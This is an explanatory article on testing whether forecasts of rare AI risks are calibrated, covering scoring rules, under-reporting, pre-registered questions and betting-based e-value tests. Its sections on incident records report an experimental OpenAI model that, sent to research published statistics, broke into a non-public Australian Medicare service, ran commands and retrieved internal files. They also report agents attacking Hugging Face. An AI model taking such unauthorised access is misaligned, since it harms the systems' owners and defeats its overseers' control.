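# Testing whether forecasts of AI risk are calibrated when the events are rare

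## What it means for a forecast of AI risk to be calibrated

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely an event is before anyone knows whether it will happen. Weather services have published such forecasts for decades. People now also publish them for dangers from artificial intelligence, such as a model becoming able to help an amateur build a biological weapon, an AI system causing a deadly accident, or AI killing a large part of humanity. Researchers collect these forecasts in surveys and tournaments, and forecasting websites display their users' combined estimates. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act also calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks by "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code does not define these methods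 and that specialists have not agreed on them.

Forecasts of AI risk should at least be calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 2% chance, about 2% occur. A single outcome almost never shows whether a forecaster is calibrated, since an event with a 2% chance can still happen. Testing calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and some forecasts of AI risk resolve much sooner than others.

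### Three kinds of forecast

A capability forecast gives the chance that a model will pass a stated test of dangerous ability by a stated date. A forecast is settled when someone decides, by rules fixed in advance, whether the event happened, and capability forecasts settle quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people forecast, among other things, whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rises happened within the year. Another question, on persuasion, never settled because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

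An incident forecast gives the chance that an AI system causes harm above a stated size within a stated period. One example is *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The combined forecast of its 135 forecasters was 75%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts, collected in May and June 2026, of the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among AI experts and 70% among superforecasters (people with outstanding records on questions about world affairs), while the general public's forecast was 35%.

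How often an incident forecast can be checked depends on the period it covers. A forecast of a 62% chance by 2050 yields one outcome, which may take 24 years to arrive. Forecasting each year separately yields an outcome every year, but the probabilities are much lower. If the risk is the same every year, 62% by 2050 is equivalent to about 4% a year. So even an event that experts think is more likely than not by 2050 is rare over periods short enough to be useful for testing.

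Forecasts of catastrophe are the hardest to check for calibration. The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period, and asked for its probability under different assumptions about AI progress. If progress is slow, the median expert gives an AI-related catastrophe a probability of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. At most one of these scenarios will happen, so at least one set of forecasts can never be scored. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports even lower forecasts from superforecasters in a 2022 tournament. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and the chance of human extinction from AI by then, which no one would survive to record, at 0.0001%.

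The meaning of "catastrophe" also varies between studies. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, but the study counted any damage above $100 billion as catastrophic. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the same threshold for its smaller "harm event".

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), warns against trusting forecasters on long-range questions because they did well on short-range ones. The report is about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It argues that a forecaster may be well calibrated on whether a model passes a given benchmark by a given year but badly calibrated on a vague question decades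 away. The warning also applies to forecasts of catastrophes, since a separate argument is needed to show that a forecaster with a good record on capability thresholds is calibrated on those too.

### Calibration, sharpness and the base rate

Write *p* for the stated probability and *Y* for the outcome, with *Y* = 1 if the event happens and *Y* = 0 if it does not. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every value of *p* that she uses,

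P(*Y* = 1 | *p*) = *p*.

A forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing riskier releases from safer ones. Suppose that developers release 1,000 models and that a serious incident follows 20 of the releases. The base rate, which is the frequency of an event in a class of comparable cases, is then 2%. A forecaster who states 2% before every release is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are of little use in deciding which releases to hold back because they are all the same. Now suppose that a colleague gives 11% to 100 of the releases and 1% to the other 900, and that incidents follow 11 of the first group and 9 of the second. He is also calibrated, and developers can use his forecasts to identify the riskier releases.

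The two differ in sharpness, which is how far forecasts move away from the base rate towards 0 or 1. In meteorology, a system that gives nearly every season the long-run frequency of an event has no sharpness and "mostly just predicts climatology", in the words of *Skill and reliability of seasonal forecasts for the Chinese energy sector* (2017). Sharpness has no value by itself, since anyone can achieve it by stating only 0 and 1. This is possible because, as *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains, sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone, whereas calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes. The usual aim, which the statistician Tilmann Gneiting and his colleagues formulated in 2007, is therefore to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

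Forecasters of AI catastrophes cannot even fall back on stating the base rate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor review the comparison classes proposed for human extinction through AI, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. They argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. This may be too strict, since every choice of comparison class takes some judgement, as they acknowledge. But two honest forecasters can choose classes whose frequencies differ a hundredfold, and they cannot determine who chose better by counting past cases.

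### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a penalty. The Brier score is the squared difference between them, (*p* − *Y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *Y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance to OpenAI's rise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The rise happened, so the penalty was (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it hadn't, the penalty would have been (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.

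The logarithmic score for a forecast with probability *p* is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. For example, Metaculus users gave a probability of about 1% on a question about AI safety that dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) wrote for the site, and the question resolved as No in January 2025. The penalty was −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. If the event had happened, the penalty would have been −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. The penalty for an event that happens grows without limit as *p* approaches 0, so a forecaster who gave it a probability of 0 would receive an infinite penalty that no later forecasts could offset.

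Both rules are proper, which means the penalty is lowest on average when the forecaster states the true probability. If an event has a 2% chance of happening, the average penalty under the Brier score is 0.0196 for a forecast of 2% and 0.0260 for a forecast of 10%.

A proper score rewards calibration and sharpness together. The forecaster who always said 2% about the 1,000 releases has an average Brier score of 0.0196, and her colleague has 0.0187. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, show how to take such an average apart:

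average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty, here 0.0196, is the score a forecaster gets by always stating the base rate. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events from non-events; it is 0 for her and 0.0009 for him. Miscalibration is 0 for both.

These differences are small because the events are rare, which is a weakness of using scores to test forecasts of AI risk. A third forecaster who stated 0 before every release would have an average Brier score of 0.0200, only 0.0004 worse than the woman who knew the base rate exactly. He would receive an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score because incidents happened, but his score would have been perfect if none had.

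### The ordinary check and its assumptions

To test calibration directly, an analyst usually groups forecasts by stated probability, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and computes how often the forecast events happened in each group. She then plots this frequency against the group's average forecast in what is called a reliability diagram. For a calibrated forecaster, the points lie on or near the diagonal.

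The diagram depends too much on how the forecasts are grouped. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew it for 86 daily forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal groups. The three diagrams look drastically different, though the forecasts and the weather are the same. They propose an algorithm that chooses the groups from the data, requiring only that the estimated frequency of rain never falls as the forecast rises.

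Even with such remedies, the analyst must still decide how large a gap from the diagonal is too large, because chance alone can move points off it. The analyst calculates how much the points would scatter if the forecaster were calibrated, then draws a band around the diagonal that contains, for example, 90% of that scatter. Points outside the band are evidence that the forecaster is miscalibrated.

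As Dimitriadis and colleagues state, the calculation of the band assumes that the cases are independent, or at least exchangeable, so that their order carries no information. Rain on successive days fits this assumption poorly. Forecasts about AI fit it even worse, because a single new model can settle several questions at once.

Classical tests also require the analyst to fix the number of forecasts before she begins. If she checks the results as they come in and stops when they look bad enough, she will reject good forecasters too often. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated this for common tests of whether one forecaster is better than another, and found that tests meant to raise a false alarm in 5% of cases did so in up to 15%. They suspect that the practice is common, because forecast data arrive one by one and analysts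 are tempted to stop early. With AI risk, this could happen when an alarming incident makes the news and prompts somebody to check the forecasts.

### How rarity defeats the check

Suppose a forecaster makes 200 independent forecasts of 1% each, and the analyst fixed that number beforehand. If the forecasts are right, the expected number of events is two. The chance of no events is 0.99^200, or 0.134, so a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right will still see none about 13% of the time, and her critics will say she exaggerated the risk. One or three events would also be unsurprising.

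An analyst who accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting a calibrated forecaster can never reject this one for overstating the danger. Even a record with no events, the strongest possible evidence of overstatement, is too likely under her own numbers. Nor can the analyst tell what the right number would have been. If the true probability were 0.1%, a tenth of what she stated, the chance of no events would be 82%, but no events would not be surprising if her forecast were right either.

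Even 200 questions would be hard to collect. The survey about OpenAI's risk levels contained four such questions for one year, and at that rate collecting 200 would take fifty years. The superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and one would need 10,000 independent forecasts at that probability to expect a single event.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a thought experiment in which two forecasters each predict a large set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so he overstates every risk below 1%. By the essay's calculation, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better. AI as Normal Technology concludes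 that a systematic overstatement of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

A forecaster's general track record, built mostly on everyday questions, is next to no evidence of how she handles rare events. If two forecasters disagree about only one event in a hundred, the outcomes of all the others hide the difference. A record that consists only of rare events can be more informative. Suppose someone states 1% for each of 300 independent events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly none will happen, and if 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be just under 5%. Such a record can therefore expose gross overstatement, at least in principle.

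### What a betting test changes

Another way to test a forecaster is to let a sceptic bet against her at her own odds. If she gives an event a 1% chance, a one-dollar bet on it pays back a hundred dollars if it happens. If her probabilities are right, no strategy for choosing these bets can be expected to make money. A sceptic who multiplies his starting capital many times over therefore gives others a reason to doubt her probabilities.

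In this argument, the analyst assumes only that the forecaster's probabilities are correct, and she assumes this in order to try to refute it. She does not need to assume that the events are independent or have a theory of how AI incidents happen. She can check the sceptic's winnings and stop the test whenever she likes. Henzi and Ziegel, who use bets of this kind to compare two forecasters, prove that the guarantee against false alarms holds for any number of forecasts, however small.

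They also note that a test that remains valid no matter when one stops has less power than a classical test whose assumptions are true, so it more often fails to expose a bad forecaster. A sceptic who ends up poor after betting against the forecaster has not shown that the forecaster was right, because the sceptic may have bet badly or had too few outcomes to bet on.

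## Setting up forecasts and outcomes so that they can be tested

In a betting test, the forecaster and the sceptic must both accept the record of what the forecaster said, when she said it and what happened. To build this record, an analyst first writes down the event, the deadline and the source that will be used to settle the question, which is by far the hardest step for AI risk. The analyst also records each probability with a time stamp, lists every question before anyone knows the outcomes, fixes the sceptic's betting rule, and names the person who will settle disputes.

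### Writing a question that can be settled

The forecast "AI will enable a serious cyberattack" has no deadline, so it can never turn out false. It also leaves open how large an attack must be to count as serious and how much an AI system must contribute to count as enabling it. Unless the analyst specifies both, a forecaster could claim credit for any theft in which the thieves used a chatbot to write their emails, and a critic could reject every attack in which a person took part.

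A version that can be settled might run as follows:

> Will a cyberattack begin in 2027 that causes more than $1 billion in damage and in which an AI system found or exploited at least one of the weaknesses the attackers used? The answer is Yes if the national cybersecurity agency of Australia, the United Kingdom or the United States confirms both facts in a report published by 31 December 2028, and otherwise No. If the agencies' estimates of the damage differ, the lowest one counts.

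The $1 billion figure comes from SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. According to Jackson and colleagues, the law treats a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Using a legal threshold avoids an argument about what "serious" means.

The question names agencies and includes a rule about estimates to deal with problems that came up at the workshop Jackson and colleagues report on. Estimates of harm vary widely between sources, and the portals that track software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's part in an attack, even when other sources confirm it. Choosing the lowest estimate is arbitrary, but it does not disadvantage the forecaster, because she knows the rule when she states her probability. The question has two dates because some attacks come to light long after they happen.

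### Thresholds that the developer declares

Many capability forecasts depend on how a developer classifies its own models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "High" capability in biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and operates a computer. The company said it would treat the launch as High as a precaution, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). Its earlier models were already "on the cusp", and it believed that several small improvements could together push a model over the threshold.

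Whether the launch settles the question "Will an OpenAI model reach High in biology by the end of 2025?" depends on what "reach" means. If OpenAI only has to treat a model as High, the answer is Yes. If OpenAI must conclude that the model meets the definition, the launch is not enough for a Yes, because the company explicitly said it had not concluded this. If the model must actually be able to help a novice, someone has to weigh the test results, which are mixed.

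ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten hard questions that required searching the literature, while its predecessor, o3, averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts rated ChatGPT agent's biological knowledge close to that of a specialist. But it scored below the median expert at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and the outside experts thought that inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skills. Some of its mistakes could have set back even semi-experienced users by months. OpenAI cautions that such tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

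The median forecast of 30% for such a rise, in the survey that Epoch AI analysed, gets a Brier penalty of 0.49 if a precautionary assignment counts as a rise and 0.09 if it does not. It is reasonable to count one, because the survey was about the levels that OpenAI would assign. The result is then good evidence about who can predict OpenAI's decisions, but much weaker evidence about who can predict what models can do.

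OpenAI's statements on cybersecurity raise the same difficulty. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, "does not reach High capability", and added that it expected models to cross that threshold soon. In February 2026 it treated the next version, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High, again without definitive evidence, because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the model as the first general-purpose model "to have implemented mitigations for High capability in Cybersecurity", which describes the safeguards rather than the model's ability.

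A developer that acts on precaution will declare that a model has reached a capability threshold before it has proof, and sometimes when it would never have found proof. A forecaster should therefore usually give the declaration a higher probability than the capability, and the analyst should write a separate question for each. She can use a measured result to resolve the capability question.

Questions about measured results also need careful wording. On the test about laboratory protocols, OpenAI first published a score of 43% for a version of o3 with web access. It later published a lower score for the same model, after doing more to exclude answers that models could find online, and reported that every model it tested scored below the median expert's 42%. The question "Will an OpenAI model score above 42%?" would have settled as Yes on the first publication and No on the second. The analyst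 should therefore specify which edition of the test and which publication count.

### Where records of incidents come from

An analyst can choose from four kinds of incident list to settle an incident forecast. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, mostly news stories, that volunteers submit and editors review. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in news from around the world. Developers publish their own disclosures. Recent laws, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the authorities.

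| Source | Coverage | Duplicates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harms of many kinds and sizes, if somebody submits them | Editors group the reports of one event | Events that nobody wrote about or submitted |
| OECD monitor | News stories that software classifies as AI incidents | Software groups the stories, and may split one event or merge two | Events that never reached the news |
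| Developers' disclosures | Events that a developer finds and decides to publish | One statement may cover several events, and later ones may add to it | Events that a developer overlooks or keeps to itself |
| Mandatory reports | Events that meet a legal definition | Two authorities may receive reports of one event | Events that a developer overlooks, and, for the public, reports that officials keep confidential |

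The participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues held worried about selection in all such data, including developers who publicise successes rather than failures. Records often show that an incident occurred without showing which tools the attackers used or what the AI system contributed. An analyst who pools several sources to fill these gaps will count some events twice, so it is safer to name one source and use its own list of incidents. (Whether linked incidents make one outcome or several is a separate matter, which belongs with correlated outcomes.)

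The best source of outcome data depends on the kind of event. Deaths usually reach the news, so a database built on news stories may be adequate for fatal accidents. When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the agent's developer may be the only one who can find out.

### An incident that took three months to surface

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI had asked the model to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions using published statistics. The model got into the non-public part of the service, ran commands there and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records.

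Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents that an Australian minister tabled in parliament. The breach took place on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address where the public can report security flaws, and the agency's staff first looked at the message the following afternoon. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the Australian government's own systems had failed to detect the breach, and that the government made it public on 24 September, 97 days after it took place.

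Suppose a forecaster had given a probability that an AI agent would gain unauthorised access to an Australian government system by 30 June 2026. An analyst who settled the question on 1 July could not have found this breach in any of the four sources, and would probably have recorded No. If she had waited until 30 September, she would have recorded Yes, because the breach had become known six days earlier.

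Waiting three months is still not a safe rule. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that OpenAI later added another case to its list, in which a model had extracted hidden information about a database of bushfires in New South Wales. OpenAI found the Australian cases only because it reviewed earlier activity after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Without that attack, the breach in June might have remained unknown. A longer wait would allow more time for late reports, but it would not help with events that no one discovers.

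### Correct forecasts that look wrong

Under-reporting can make a well-calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 1,000 independent events a 4% chance, and 40 happen. If only half of those reach the database, the analyst counts 20, a rate of 2%, and the forecaster appears to have doubled the risk. The ordinary check assumes that every event is recorded. Under that assumption, the chance of counting 20 or fewer would be less than one in a thousand, so the check would reject her forecasts. A forecaster who gave each event a 2% chance, half the true risk, would look perfectly calibrated.

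If the true probability of an event is *p* and a share *r* of events reaches the database, the database shows a frequency of about *r* × *p*. An analyst who knew that *r* was 0.5 could divide the observed 2% by 0.5 to get 4%. But the database does not contain *r*. Its 20 entries could represent 20 events that were all reported, 40 events of which half were reported, or 200 events of which a tenth were reported. The share also changes over time. For example, a new reporting law can increase the number of entries even if no more incidents happen than before.

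It is better to make the report part of the event, as in the question about cyberattacks, which settles as Yes only if an agency confirms the facts. A forecaster who believes that the risk is 4% and that half of such incidents come to light will then state 2%, and the test is fair to her. But the test now covers her judgements of both the risk and the reporting, so if she fails, the analyst cannot tell which judgement was wrong.

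For existing forecasts about the events themselves, the analyst can try several values of *r* and see whether the verdict changes. In the example, 20 entries are compatible with a true probability of 4% if between 50% and 70% of events reach the database. If 90% do, the expected number of entries is 36, and the chance of 20 or fewer is about 0.3%. The verdict then depends on an estimate of the reporting rate, which critics can dispute as easily as the forecast. Restricting the test to severe incidents should reduce the problem, because they are harder to overlook, but it also leaves fewer events.

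### Recording the probability and its date

Nobody can show that an undated forecast was made before the outcome was known. Dates also matter because forecasters change their minds. If someone says 5% in January and 95% the day before an announcement in December, she and her critics will remember different forecasts. The analyst should keep every revision and decide in advance which ones to score, such as the forecast in place on the first day of each month.

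The record should also name the forecaster, since some people learn outcomes early. From 12 August to 10 September, members of OpenAI's security team knew about the Medicare breach but the Australian government did not. A team member who forecast the breach in those weeks would have been reporting something that had already happened.

Some forecasts are too sensitive to publish immediately, such as those about a weakness in a particular system. The forecaster can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the forecast's text. The hash does not reveal the text, but once she publishes the text, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that she has not altered a word.

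### Listing every question before the outcomes are known

Without a list of forecasts drawn up in advance, people will look for forecasts only after a dramatic event and check only those about that event, which rewards exaggeration. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives examples from economics and seismology. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, the press attributed superior ability to economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter. The scientists had not warned the public, and a higher court acquitted them only in 2015.

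The effect is easy to calculate for forecasts of events that either happen or do not. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 model releases led to a serious incident, and the forecaster stated 2% before each release. Suppose an alarmist stated 90% before each. Over all the releases, the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.0196 and the alarmist's is 0.794, which is far worse. But if a journalist looks only at the 20 releases that led to incidents, the forecaster's score is 0.960 and the alarmist's is 0.010. The alarmist then seems to have foreseen every incident, although his forecasts do not distinguish dangerous releases from safe ones.

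Lerch and colleagues show the same effect for forecasts of quantities. They simulated 10,000 outcomes that varied around zero and were only partly predictable. One forecaster made the best possible use of the information available in advance. Another, whom they call the extremist, added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, it was 2.12 for the first forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist. This reversal disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because a good forecaster then predicts the extreme cases, but AI incidents are hardly that predictable.

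Forecasters have a reason to exaggerate risk if they know that people will evaluate their forecasts only after an extreme event. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that exaggeration then brings them great credit if the event happens and no penalty if it doesn't. Critics of AI forecasts can make the opposite selection by collecting only the warnings that did not come true. Evaluating a complete list of forecasts prevents both kinds of selection.

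The analyst may still test only part of the list if she selects forecasts by something that everyone knew when the forecaster stated the probability. She could include only forecasts about cybersecurity, for instance, or only those above 10%, but not only the questions that settled as Yes, because nobody knew the outcomes then. Henzi and Ziegel build this kind of selection into their betting test by having the sceptic bet nothing on the excluded forecasts, so his money stays the same.

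If forecasters give a whole distribution, such as the probabilities of different amounts of damage, an evaluator can also use a scoring rule that gives more weight to the high amounts and is still proper. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the good forecaster again beat the extremist under such a rule, by 0.018 to 0.575. But in their other experiments, tests based on weighted rules were generally no better at detecting poor forecasts than those based on ordinary scores.

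### Fixing the betting rule

A betting rule determines which side the sceptic takes on each question and how much of his money he stakes. If he chooses his bets after the outcomes are known, his winnings aren't evidence against the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events. The chance that at least one of them happens is 63%. If one does, the sceptic can claim that he would have staked his only dollar on that event and turned it into $100, which would seem to refute the forecaster even though every forecast was correct.

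The rule for sizing bets can differ between questions. Henzi and Ziegel let the size of each bet depend on everything known when the forecaster states her probability, including earlier forecasts and their results, but not on anything that comes out later. For example, a sceptic who bet in July 2026 could not have used the breach of 19 June, because it had happened but had not yet come out.

### Naming who settles disputes

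Even a carefully written question can end in a dispute when accounts of the event differ. Information Age reports that OpenAI told the Australian agency in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or access keys). According to IT-Online, the company's statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from the same service. A question asking whether an AI agent would obtain credentials from a government system would have been answered No based on the email and Yes based on the statement.

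The statement also describes a health reporting system in the state of Victoria, where agents used an exposed access key to retrieve statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear whether the information should have been accessible, since that depends on the policies of the agency that owns it. A forecaster who gave unauthorised access a low probability and a sceptic who bet against her will each interpret the incident in their own favour. Unless they agreed on an arbiter beforehand, the loser can reject the result.

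The arbiter should have no stake in the outcome and should decide without seeing the probabilities or the bets. The rules should state which account prevails when two conflict and set a date after which new information no longer reopens a question. They should also cover questions that become impossible to settle, as happened when OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. Cancelling the bets on these questions and returning the stakes can bias the results. If a developer tends to drop a category when its models are getting close to the threshold, the cancelled questions will mostly concern events that were about to happen, and forecasters who warned of them will lose the credit. To avoid this, the analyst can name a substitute in advance, such as an outside evaluator who applies the developer's last published definition.

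## Testing forecasts by betting against them

Once the record exists, an analyst can run the test in a spreadsheet. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes the test as a game with three players. Forecaster states probabilities, Skeptic starts with a capital of 1 and bets against them, and Reality, the name for whatever determines the outcomes, decides each bet.

### One round of the game

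In round *n*, Forecaster states a probability *p*ₙ for an event. Skeptic sees this number and buys *s*ₙ tickets, each of which costs *p*ₙ and pays 1 if the event happens. Write *y*ₙ = 1 if it happens and *y*ₙ = 0 if it doesn't. Skeptic's capital then moves from *K*ₙ₋₁ to

*K*ₙ = *K*ₙ₋₁ + *s*ₙ(*y*ₙ − *p*ₙ).

Suppose Skeptic has $1 and Forecaster states a probability of 2%. Skeptic buys three tickets for 6 cents. If the event happens, the tickets pay $3 and he ends with $3.94. If it doesn't, he has 94 cents left. If he thinks the risk is lower than Forecaster says, he can also sell tickets, which makes *s*ₙ negative. By selling half a ticket, he gains 1 cent if nothing happens and loses 49 cents if the event happens.

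Skeptic must choose his stakes so that his capital cannot fall below 0. With $1 and a forecast of 2%, he can buy at most 50 tickets, which would cost him everything, and sell at most 1.02, because he has to be able to pay the buyer if the event happens. Without this rule, he could double his stake on credit after every loss, and with unlimited credit he would almost certainly come out ahead even against correct odds.

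If Forecaster's probability is right, no stake gives Skeptic an advantage. He gains *s*ₙ(1 − *p*ₙ) with probability *p*ₙ and loses *s*ₙ*p*ₙ with probability 1 − *p*ₙ, so his expected gain is

*s*ₙ[*p*ₙ(1 − *p*ₙ) − (1 − *p*ₙ)*p*ₙ] = 0.

In *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, Shafer (2023) adds rules that prevent selective reporting. Skeptic may not bring in new money after he has lost some. If he makes several series of bets against the same forecaster, each with its own capital, he must report his total final capital divided by his total starting capital, not just the results of the series he won.

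### From Ville to e-values

The French mathematician Jean Ville introduced bets of this kind in his 1939 thesis, where he criticized Richard von Mises's theory of random sequences. Von Mises had imagined a gambler who could only choose which rounds to bet on, and Ville let the gambler vary his stakes as well. Ville proved that if a theory gives some set of outcomes a probability of zero, there is a betting strategy that makes the gambler infinitely rich whenever the outcomes fall in that set.

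Vovk and colleagues state a version for probabilities above zero. If a set of outcomes chosen in advance has a probability below 5%, Skeptic has a strategy that multiplies his capital by more than 20 whenever the outcomes fall in that set. In principle, a statistician can therefore recast any ordinary significance test as a bet. For a test at the 5% level, the crudest way is to stake everything on the test rejecting, which pays 20 times the stake if it does and nothing otherwise.

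Ramdas and Wang (2025) point out in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that Ville was not trying to test hypotheses. The link to forecasting owes much to the British statistician Philip Dawid, who formulated the prequential principle in 1984 (the word combines "predictive" and "sequential"). It holds that people should judge a forecaster only by the forecasts she made and the outcomes that followed, not by how she arrived at her numbers or what she would have said if events had gone differently. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk later built a theory of probability on betting games, in books of 2001 and 2019, and their games fit Dawid's principle well. Skeptic needs no access to Forecaster's model, and Forecaster need not have one. This is useful for AI risk, where many forecasts come from judgement alone.

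An e-value is the payoff of a bet that costs 1 and has an expected payoff of at most 1 if the tested claim is true. Ramdas and Wang recount that they and three other researchers agreed on the name during a video call in 2020. The "e" can stand for "expectation" or "evidence". Skeptic's capital over successive bets is called a test martingale. It starts at 1, never falls below 0 and is not expected to grow if the forecasts are right.

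### How much to stake

To size his bet, Skeptic needs an alternative, which is the probability *q* that he thinks is nearer the truth than *p*. He then buys enough tickets to multiply his capital by

- *q*/*p* if the event happens,
- (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) if it does not.

The number of tickets that achieves this is *s*ₙ = *K*ₙ₋₁(*q* − *p*)/[*p*(1 − *p*)]. Statisticians call the two factors likelihood ratios, because each divides the probability that Skeptic gave to the actual outcome by the probability that Forecaster gave to it. If Skeptic thought the event four times as likely as Forecaster did, and it happens, his capital quadruples.

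To check that this bet is fair to Forecaster, suppose that *p* is right. The expected factor is then

*p* × *q*/*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1.

The result is 1 for every *q*, so the payoff is an e-value whatever Skeptic believes. He can reinvest all his capital in each round, so the payoffs multiply.

Skeptic could stake more. If Forecaster states 2% and the true probability is 8%, Skeptic maximises his expected winnings by staking all his capital, since each dollar buys 50 tickets, which together return $4 on average. But 92% of the time he would lose everything and have nothing left to bet in later rounds. Because his capital multiplies from round to round, a better measure of a strategy is its growth rate, the expected rise in the logarithm of capital per forecast. Henzi and Ziegel show that the likelihood-ratio bet has the highest growth rate of all fair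 bets if *q* is the true probability. In this example its growth rate is about 0.053, so in a long series Skeptic's capital would grow by roughly 5% per forecast.

### An example with 38 forecasts

Suppose Forecaster gives each of a series of AI models a 2% chance of causing a serious incident within a month of its release, and that each question settles before she states her next forecast. Skeptic thinks the chance is 8%. Every incident multiplies his capital by 0.08/0.02 = 4, and every month without one multiplies it by 0.92/0.98, or about 0.939. Incidents follow the 10th, 22nd, 30th and 38th releases.

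| Forecast with an incident | Capital just before | Capital just after |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| 22nd | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 30th | 2.9 | 11.6 |
| 38th | 7.5 | 29.9 |

Skeptic loses 43% of his money before the first incident, and he loses some of his gains in each quiet month between incidents. After the 38th forecast he has won four bets and lost 34, so his capital is 4⁴ × (0.92/0.98)³⁴, or 29.9. At a false alarm level of 5%, the analyst rejects the forecasts once his capital reaches 1/0.05 = 20, so she rejects them after the 38th forecast.

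An analyst who had decided beforehand to look at exactly 38 forecasts could have made a stronger claim. If 2% were the correct probability each time, the chance of four or more incidents would be about 0.7%, whereas a capital of 29.9 corresponds to an error rate of about 3.3% (1 divided by 29.9). The betting result is weaker because the test allows the analyst to look after every forecast and stop at any of them.

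### Why the analyst may stop at any time

By Ville's inequality, if the forecasts are right, the probability that a bettor's capital, starting at 1, ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This bound holds no matter when or how often an analyst checks the capital.

To prove this for α = 5%, suppose that Skeptic stops betting as soon as he has 20. This is a permitted strategy, so his expected capital after any number of rounds is still 1. His capital is never negative, so his expected capital is at least 20 times the probability that he reaches 20. That probability is therefore at most 1/20, or 5%. The argument works for 38 rounds or 38 million, but it would fail if Skeptic could go into debt.

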